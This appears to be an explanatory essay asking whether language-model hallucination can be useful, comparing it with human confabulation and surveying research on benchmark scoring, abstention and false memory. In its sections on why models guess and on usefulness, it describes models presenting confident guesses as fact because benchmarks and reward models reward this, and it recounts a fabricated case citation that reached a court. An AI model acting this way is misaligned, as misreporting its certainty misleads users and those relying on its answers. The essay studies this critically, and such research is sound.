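# Whether hallucination in language models is useful or harmful

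## What a hallucination is and what would make one useful

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact although neither the model's input nor the world supports it. Typical examples are a wrong birthday, a nonexistent book and a made-up court decision. Most researchers regard hallucinations as faults and try to remove them. A minority compare them to confabulation, in which people sometimes give sincere but ill-grounded accounts of their own past or motives. These researchers argue that such invention may serve conversation or creative work. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the meanings of "hallucination" and "useful", which writers use in several ways.

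### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) describes this process as a single function applied repeatedly to its own growing output.

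The probabilities come from pretraining, the stage in which developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of text well. The model learns which continuations are plausible, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* distinguishes from retrieving verified facts. Almost any text that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" continues with a date, so the model learns to produce a date there. If his birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for ranking the right day above the other 364, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one.

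In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors about the world and departures from a source

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". That definition covers the birthday example, but models also summarise, translate and answer questions about documents, and there an output can misrepresent the document. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) therefore separates factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the input or the instructions. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is a factuality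 error. If a model is given a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and reports that plastic disrupts city recycling, it makes a faithfulness error. Faithfulness errors also include writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence, but this asserts nothing false, so it falls outside the definition used here.

True additions are harder to classify. Alansari and Luqman imagine a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. In an answer to a general question, the addition is harmless if true. In a summary of a document that never mentions 1797, the same addition is misleading, because readers expect a summary to report what the document contains. Whether something is a hallucination therefore depends on what the output presents as fact.

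A rival definition ignores whether a statement is true. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework, due to Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it would make some hallucinations useful by definition, because every new idea would be a hallucination and some new ideas are useful. If the training text contains no errors, then every factual error is absent from it, as Kalai and colleagues note, so this definition counts all factual errors as hallucinations, along with true statements that are new.

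### Four test cases

A short story written on request is not a hallucination, even though its characters never lived, because neither writer nor reader takes them for real. Kalai and colleagues make the same exception when they write that a finished model should not output confident falsehoods unless someone has asked for fiction. Alansari and Luqman instead distinguish creativity from hallucination by purpose, since creativity is deliberate and hallucination is typically not intended by the designer or the user. They concede that some cases are unclear, because people sometimes value hallucinated material when they are looking for ideas. Judging content by whether it is presented as fact has the advantage that nobody needs to know what, if anything, a model intends.

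A guess is not a hallucination if the model marks it as a guess. A model that says "I don't know the date, but I would guess autumn" claims only to lean toward autumn. But the confidence it states has to be accurate. If a model says it is "90% sure" of answers that turn out right half the time, its stated confidence is false. Researchers call the match between stated confidence and actual success calibration.

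Outdated facts are a borderline case. A model that names Chang'an as China's capital repeats something that was once true. Xu classes this as outdated knowledge and reserves "hallucination" for false memorisation, where the output conflicts with the training data, and false generalisation, where the model extends a pattern to a case it does not fit. This usage seems preferable because the model invented nothing and needs only newer information, whereas a model that does not know someone's birthday may need to decline to answer. A strict reader could still object that the claim is now false and misleads people either way.

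The invented court case fails every test of usefulness. In *Garner v. Kadince*, before the Utah Court of Appeals in May 2025, a petition cited a decision called *Royer v. Nelson*. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, an unlicensed law clerk took the citation from ChatGPT, neither lawyer on the case checked the petition, and the opposing side showed that the decision existed only in ChatGPT's output. The database lists a penalty of $1,000. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 such rulings in the database. The company Vaquill reports that by 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. These figures reflect how often courts notice the problem, in a period when many more lawyers and litigants began using the tools, so they don't measure how often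 models err.

### Why models guess

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their argument, which appeared in *Nature*, compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge of validity: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Now test this judge on a mixture, half valid texts and half random errors, and write err_iiv ("is it valid") for its rate of mistakes. The rate at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

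err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

δ measures a form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must also generate false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, say in an obituary, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

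Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why models still guess after further training instead of answering "I don't know". They compare models to students in an exam. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or a blank scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining (declining to answer, or admitting ignorance). Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers consider such scores when choosing data, methods and models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward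 models, the automatic scorers used in later training, also encourage guessing if they favour confident and detailed answers over accurate ones.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint prints 2, which contradicts its own formula), so a guess that is 50% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

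| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

To show this incentive, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 per error, the safeguard raised the score on the same answers from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored worse at penalties of 3 and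 9 than a model that never answers.

Stating the rule may have less effect than it seems to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of their training. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. These models responded to the mention of abstaining but hardly at all to the threshold. The result may not apply to the largest models, which did respond to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' test, but it shows that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model judges well when to abstain.

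Changing the reward during training is a more direct route. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers substantially without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But not every false answer is a guess under uncertainty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A model may be confident in a misconception because it appeared often in the training text, and a confidence threshold would then let the answer through.

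Researchers disagree about whether hallucination could disappear entirely. Vempala, a co-author of the guessing argument, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that he sees no reason in principle why later training could not bring it to zero. Xu replies in effect that a model safe from all false generalisation would have to stop generalising. Yet a model told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should still work out 1 × 2. Vempala and Xu can both be right, because a model can reach zero by abstaining, but it would then withhold some good answers.

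### How often current models hallucinate

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. It reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 leads the harder version released in October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with a net score of 67 and correct answers to 79% of all the questions.

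The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not get right; the rest are questions it declined or answered only in part. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third lowest at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older version of the test and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. The most knowledgeable models are thus not the most likely to decline when they lack the right answer, and a model with a higher hallucination rate can still give a user fewer wrong answers overall if it knows more.

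### Useful to whom, and compared with what

In the scoring table, a guess with a 50% chance of being right is worth half a point to a test-taker under plain accuracy, and minus one point to someone for whom an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Anyone who claims that hallucination is useful therefore has to say who benefits. It may be the speaker, since a person who bluffs can keep looking competent. It is unclear what a model would gain, and the nearest candidate is a better benchmark score, which benefits its developer. The reader may gain or lose, depending on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. The benefit may also go to a larger process, such as a search that generates many candidate answers and checks each one, where the only harm from a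 wrong candidate is the time taken to reject it.

Calling a hallucination useful also requires comparing it with an alternative. A false answer is usually worse than the true one, but a model that guesses often cannot supply the true one. The model can always abstain, but a wrong answer can easily be more useful than "I don't know" because it may still suggest something the reader can work with. The hardest alternative to beat is the same content marked as a guess. If the reader would benefit just as much from "perhaps it was autumn", the benefit comes from the content and not from its presentation as fact. A defender of hallucination must therefore find some benefit that would be lost if the answer were marked as a guess. Such a benefit is possible, because hedges have drawbacks too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which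 no person would want to hear.

One candidate for such a good is a communicative function, which is something an utterance does for the people in a conversation, such as informing them, reassuring them or keeping the talk going. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of what hearers expect. He argued that conversation is cooperative and that hearers assume speakers follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Under the maxim of quantity, they should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more.

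The maxims of quantity and quality can conflict. In Grice's example, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less informative than the traveller needs, so the traveller infers that the speaker knows no more. A hallucinated street address would appear to satisfy quantity but would violate quality, and the traveller could no longer tell that the speaker didn't know the exact location. Binary benchmarks reward replacing a vague answer with a specific guess, because they give credit for "30 September" when it happens to be right and never for "sometime in autumn".

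Grice's account presupposes a hearer who draws inferences, and much of what models now write has no such hearer. Open-ended text is prose for a human reader with no fixed format, for instance "Bergen will probably be wet tomorrow, so take a coat." Structured output is text in a fixed format that a program reads. One common format is JSON, which pairs names with values:

`{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}`

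This is a tool call, which names a function and its arguments for software to execute. A schema specifies which tools, fields and types of value are allowed. Alansari and Luqman note that models fabricate less when they choose from a few preset options than when they write freely, and a schema narrows the options in a similar way. But the "city" field still accepts any string of letters, including a city the user never mentioned. The call also has no place for the "probably" in the sentence about Bergen. Unless the designer has added a field for confidence or a way to ask the user, the program cannot distinguish a guessed value from a known one, and the comparison no longer includes a marked guess.

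## Confabulation in people and what it does for them

People looking for a benefit that a false answer can bring only when it is not marked as false usually start from research on human confabulation. Confabulators believe what they say, so they are not lying.

In *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, the philosophers Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018) retell the case of HW, a man with widespread damage to the frontal part of his brain. HW correctly said that he was married and had four children. When an interviewer asked how long he had been married, he said four months, but it had been 30 years. The interviewer then asked how he had four children after four months, and HW said that they were adopted, which was also false. Psychologists call this second answer a secondary confabulation because it reconciles an earlier false answer with something the person knows.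 It made HW's story more coherent but less accurate.

### False beliefs and ill-grounded beliefs

Some researchers define confabulation as an inaccurate story or false belief that a person maintains against the evidence. Others define it as a claim made by someone who fails to notice that the relevant evidence does not support it. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers the second definition because a person without evidence can be right by luck. If HW had happened to answer correctly with "30 years", he would have had no better basis for his answer.

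Bortolotti illustrates the difference with imaginary shoppers. Sylvia and Roberto each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believes this and chooses the pair for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings, but she gives her real reason, so she does not confabulate. Roberto unknowingly chooses the pair because of its position, so his explanation is a confabulation, and in giving it he also comes to believe something false about the stockings. Freya, choosing between nightgowns that do differ, is also swayed by position but says she chose hers because it was softer, and it is in fact the softest. She confabulates about her reason but believes nothing false about the nightgown, and her mistake harms her less than Roberto's harms him.

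### Answers to questions and unprompted stories

HW confabulated in answer to questions, which is called provoked confabulation. In spontaneous confabulation, patients volunteer false memories and may act on them, for example by setting out for a job that ended years ago. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman drew this distinction in 1987.

Provoked confabulation can occur without a gap in memory. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients deny that their left arm is paralysed. In 1995, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described one such patient, FD. He asked her to point at his nose with her paralysed left hand. The hand did not move, but she told him that she was pointing and that it was about two inches from his nose. FD had the evidence in front of her, unlike HW, who could not retrieve the facts about his marriage.

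The argument that confabulation is useful mostly concerns provoked cases, where the speaker is answering a question and has the obvious alternative of saying "I don't know".

### How healthy people explain their choices

People without brain damage also confabulate. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described two surveys in which they asked passers-by in shops which of four garments was the best quality, and why. One survey used four different nightgowns (378 people) and the other four identical pairs of nylon stockings (52 people). People favoured the garment furthest to the right, and with the stockings they preferred it to the leftmost pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

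Another of their experiments suggests where such reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading the extract predicted almost exactly the same effect. This similarity is what we would expect if both groups relied on general ideas about what moves readers.

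Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Ben Newell and David Shanks proposed in 2014 that position did not determine the choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that ignorance of the causes therefore does not show that introspection fails. The effect of position also appears only in the totals for the group, so nobody can tell whether a particular shopper resembled Bortolotti's Roberto or Sylvia.

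In split-brain patients, the experimenter knows what caused each action. Surgeons had treated these patients' epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards each half receives visual information from only one side and controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can speak. Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. When they asked about the shovel, he replied that he needed it to clean out the chicken shed. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began his answer with "Oh, that's simple," although his speaking hemisphere had no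 information about the snow.

*A little history goes a long way* recounts a similar test, in which researchers flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and explained that he had needed to stretch. This test requires an unusual patient, since Gazzaniga reports that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. The shovel test avoids this limitation because it needs only pictures.

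Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a system that seeks reasons for events. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* extends the idea to people with damage like FD's, who may lack awareness of their condition because the damage keeps information from reaching the interpreter. Gazzaniga considers the system useful, because someone who asks why an event happened can cope better when it happens again. But it also leads people to see patterns that aren't there. In one test, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order, and people had to guess its next position. Always guessing "top", which rats are more likely to do, would have been right 80% of the time. People looked for a pattern and were right 68% of the time, which is the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 +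 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to achieve similar control in healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when later reports were included. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this choice blindness.

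Independent raters judged the reasons for the swapped faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons were clearly confabulated because they could apply only to the wrong face, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others fitted the face originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the face in the participant's hand was solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face, so a missed swap does not always prove a confabulation. Because the two sets of reasons were so similar, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people partly invent their reasons for real choices too.

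### Bortolotti's case for confabulation

Bortolotti accepts that confabulated explanations are faulty but argues that they can still help people gain knowledge. Her first premise is that confabulators lack the information for a better explanation. Roberto, for example, has never heard of position effects. In another of her examples, a company director hires Tim over the equally qualified Arya because of an unconscious bias. Even after a workshop on implicit bias, the director may refuse to believe she is biased, or may find the true explanation too far-fetched to consider. The director also does not know she lacks information, so it does not occur to her to say "I don't know".

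The experiments on choice support this premise, but it holds less firmly for healthy people than for HW. Bortolotti grants that people can learn what influences choices, and she considers teaching schoolchildren about it. The premise doesn't justify leaving people ignorant of these influences, even if it may excuse the answers they give now.

Her second premise is that giving an explanation supports a person's sense of being a competent and coherent agent. The director who says she valued confidence and experience can see herself as someone who hires for good reasons, and she may apply those reasons to the next candidate. The accurate explanation would do less for her self-image, just as few shoppers would feel discerning after saying "it must have been the position". The evidence for this premise comes mostly from patients with memory loss, and for healthy people Bortolotti relies largely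 on analogy.

The third premise is that this sense of agency brings gains in knowledge that silence would not. Bortolotti draws on research suggesting that people with a flattering view of themselves persist longer, plan better and solve problems more effectively. She also cites a 2005 study by Wells and Iyengar, in which graduates who played down the inconsistency of their preferences were more likely to get desirable job offers. As she describes them, these findings concern confidence and consistency, and none compares people who confabulated with people who admitted ignorance. Getting a job offer is also not a gain in knowledge. Confabulation could plausibly lead to knowledge, since someone who keeps working on a problem has more chances to solve it, but this remains a conjecture.

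Philosophers such as Krista Lawlor and Peter Carruthers have taken confabulation as evidence that people have no special authority over their own minds. Bortolotti replies that the shoppers know what they chose and lack only knowledge of the causes. This reply works for the stockings case, but choice blindness is harder to explain this way because people defended choices they had not made. Bortolotti sets it aside, noting only that some interpretations are compatible with her view. If a person builds a coherent self-image on reasons given for such a choice, part of that image rests on a preference they never expressed.

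The social version of the argument, which does not depend on self-image, is that an explanation gives other people something to examine and correct. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has emphasised this function of argument. If the director says that Tim had more experience, a colleague who has seen both CVs can point out that he did not, whereas the colleague would have nothing to check if she said only "I preferred him".

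A confident wrong answer could also end the conversation, because it suggests that the speaker already knows. Bortolotti concedes that "I don't know" may be better at starting a discussion if listeners think there is an answer the speaker doesn't know, but it is worse if they think the choice had no reason. A hedged guess, such as "perhaps it was his experience", would avoid that misunderstanding and still give the colleague a claim to check. Hedging therefore seems to preserve the social benefit, though it weakens the speaker's own sense of having chosen for good reasons.

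Being corrected can also make people trust a speaker less. Anyone can see that Roberto's stockings are identical, so a listener can easily correct him, but will also think he is a poor judge of stockings. Freya's claim about softness is correct, so she keeps her credibility, and nobody has a reason to question her account of why she chose the nightgown.

### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti calls some faulty beliefs and explanations "epistemically innocent", where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge. She and Sullivan-Bissett set two conditions for a distorted memory:

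- **Epistemic benefit:** the memory brings the person a significant gain in knowledge, or prevents a serious loss.
- **No alternatives:** no less distorted memory that would bring the same benefit is available to that person.

The idea comes from criminal law, where self-defence can justify an act that would otherwise be an offence, and duress can excuse one. An innocent memory may still do more harm than good, because the conditions do not require the good to outweigh the harm.

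The clearest examples come from dementia. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a woman who remembers walking on the beach with her parents that morning, although the walk took place 60 years earlier. The memory misleads her about her age and about whether her parents are alive. But it also preserves the fact that she lived near the sea as a girl and loved those walks, and she may have no accurate memory to replace it. RM, a man with brain damage from a car accident, had once been "player of the year" in school football but often said he had won the title four or five years in a row. His relatives confirmed that several of his stories were false versions of real events.

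Patients with such memories give unreliable accounts of their own lives. A doctor who needs to know what happened this morning cannot rely on what the woman says. Listeners who catch a falsehood may stop trusting the speaker, who may then withdraw from conversation, so the distortion can end the social exchange that is supposed to be its benefit. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept that both outcomes occur, but reply that these patients should be compared with a patient who has nothing to say about the past. They add that the balance of benefit and harm is more favourable when memory loss is progressive than when others can easily correct the mistake.

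Parts of their argument have empirical support. People with Alzheimer's disease who lose memories of their own lives also tend to have a vaguer and more negative sense of self. Another study found that even a little social interaction improved memory and cognitive performance. But they cite no study that follows the whole chain from a distorted memory to more conversation to more knowledge, and they acknowledge that the claim needs more evidence.

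The claimed benefits also don't require listeners to endorse what is false. The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou describes how rehabilitation staff responded to RM's stories with interest, without directly confirming or contradicting them, and discreetly added correct background facts where they could. SPECAL, a more controversial method of dementia care, encourages carers to go along with false beliefs. The Alzheimer's Society in Britain has objected to it as "systematic deception".

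### When an invented answer becomes a memory

A confabulation can also outlast the conversation that produced it. In 1998 Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed participants nine minutes of a film and then asked about events that were not in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other was told to answer only when certain. In a later test, people made to guess sometimes remembered their guesses as things they had seen. Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect.

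*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 laboratory studies with 1,387 participants. Forcing people to answer increased the invented details they reported by an average of 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00). At that effect size, about 73% of people forced to answer would report more invented details than the average person in the comparison group.

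The size of the effect depended heavily on the comparison. The average was 1.12 in studies that compared each person's memory for details they had been forced to invent with their responses to entirely new false details. In studies that compared separate groups of people, it was 0.32, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.70, which is compatible with no effect. Riesthuis and colleagues suspect that the questions themselves cause part of the effect. Asking which logo was on a suspect's shirt implies that there was a logo, and people may later remember one even if nobody made them guess.

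Forcing people to answer may not be necessary either. In three of the studies, participants who were allowed to say "I don't know" but answered anyway formed more false memories than participants who had to answer, by 0.36 standard deviations. The comparison is uneven because these studies left out people who declined, and those who answered freely may already have believed what they said. Still, HW and the shoppers also answered freely and believed their answers, so they resemble this group more than the forced one.

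Invented events take longer to become false memories than invented details do. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed participants a film scene in which a camp counsellor falls over, told them falsely that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank. After one week, the researchers found no reliable effect among participants they had warned about questions on events that never happened. After eight weeks, both warned and unwarned participants reported the prank as real, including people who had rejected it at one week. Chrobak and Zaragoza think that an invention is more likely to enter memory when it explains something the person really saw. If so, the coherence that Bortolotti counts among the benefits of confabulation also makes a false answer harder to get rid of.

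In several experiments, interviewers told some participants that their invented answer was correct and gave others a neutral "O.K." Those told they were correct formed more false memories and were more confident in them. The social argument for confabulation therefore holds only if the listener knows better and says so, because a listener who simply agrees can turn a guess into a lasting false memory.

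## Where language models resemble confabulating people and where they do not

A language model that invents a birthday behaves much as HW did when he misstated the length of his marriage. Each gives a specific, plausible answer where "I don't know" would have been accurate. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, take this as a reason to drop the word "hallucination". They prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply perception or consciousness. Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a model has no sensory experiences.

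In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for false text. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes insert words nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or unclear. In their view, people and models show similar observable behaviour but produce it through fundamentally different mechanisms. This matters for Bortolotti's argument because a model could imitate a confabulating person perfectly and still lack whatever makes confabulation valuable.

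### Filling a gap

HW could not retrieve the facts about his marriage, so he gave plausible details instead. General ideas about how life usually goes can fill in for a person's missing memory, much as patterns common to many training texts fill in for a fact a model lacks. The two mechanisms are alike in the abstract sense that both replace something specific with something typical.

Confabulating people and language models make false statements for different reasons. de Boer and colleagues describe a kind of editor in the human mind that compares a retrieved memory with other memories and with the task at hand. Confabulation occurs when this editor fails. A basic language model has no such editor, and it produces true and false answers by the same process. Smith and colleagues suggest that the random element in choosing tokens probably accounts for the false ones. Randomness can't be the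 whole explanation, because models also make mistakes when the software always picks the most probable token.

Nor does every false answer fill a gap. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether models that answer wrongly could have answered correctly. They put short factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without giving them documents or a search tool. They then asked each question again in up to 30 different wordings that added no hints, with several instructions and five settings for choosing tokens. They sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

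- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the other attempts produced the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt produced a wrong answer, and none expressed uncertainty.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt was right, but at least one included something like "I don't know". Kim and colleagues do not count these as hallucinations.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

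Kim and colleagues first used three instructions that asked only for an answer. They then added a fourth: "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten wordings per question, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three asking only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one allowing "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

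In more than half of the cases, the model could produce the right answer to a question it had got wrong. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears, because a single right answer was enough for a question to count. A model guessing among ten equally likely answers would be right at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the wordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Some of these successes were probably luck, although many questions in these collections have far more than ten possible answers, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

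Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven based on estimates of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Part of this gap follows from defining a confabulation as an error that rewording does not fix. But the gap also appeared with methods that use no rewording, which suggests a real difference between the two kinds of error.

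A semantic illusion is more like the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel than HW's answers, because the patient's brain held the information but the hemisphere that spoke couldn't access it. Smith and colleagues similarly compare a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right one to correct it, and propose that a human overseer could supply the correction. The analogy gives a good reason to check a model's answers from outside, but it doesn't explain why one wording of a question gets a correct answer and another doesn't.

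"Confabulation" also has a nearly opposite technical meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices). When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. That paper calls the wrong answer a confabulation, but under Kim and colleagues' definition it is a semantic illusion, because the model gets it right on another attempt. The definitions differ even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so any reported rate of confabulation means little without its definition.

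### Fluency, confidence and intent

Like the people who defended choices they had never made, models sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. But HW was confident because he believed his answer, whereas Kim and colleagues call a model's answer confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty. Training on plainly worded text and benchmarks that reward guessing can explain such wording even if the model does not believe the answer, so the resemblance here is in behaviour.

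*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compares a person's invented answers with a model's. One English-speaking non-expert answered 212 questions without knowing the answers or looking anything up. The questions covered nine fields, including medicine, finance, law and programming. Marín paired each false answer with a verified one of similar length, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

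Marín analysed the texts with embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar wording and topics lie close together. Marín tested whether the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one did, which would happen half the time by chance. The ranges below cover four embedding models. Marín drew 500 examples from HaluEval, a widely used collection of false answers written by ChatGPT.

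| Source of the false answers | Correct answer lay closer to the question | Similarity of false answer to correct one (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| The non-expert | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

The person's false answers were about as hard to identify as Claude's, and both were much harder than the benchmark's. A second kind of detector, which judges whether one text follows logically from another, picked the correct answer over the person's false one only 57.5% of the time.

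The test's accuracy also varied widely by subject. It identified the correct answer in 87.8% of pairs from fields that call for explanations, but in only 56.9%, little better than chance, from fields where answers have a fixed form. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person described a way of correcting misfolded proteins, with vocabulary from a neighbouring part of biology. That vocabulary made the answer easier to recognise as wrong. When asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows sharing a value, the person described splitting a query across several computers. This answer had the form of a correct one and differed only in the facts.

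The study has a single human participant, whose habits may not be typical. That person knew they were guessing, as did the participants in the forced confabulation experiments, but HW did not. Claude was following an instruction to write falsehoods. Marín warns that such instructions leave traces in other benchmarks, and the same could be true here. The two sets of invented answers look alike to a detector, but we can learn little from this about how people or models come to make sincere mistakes.

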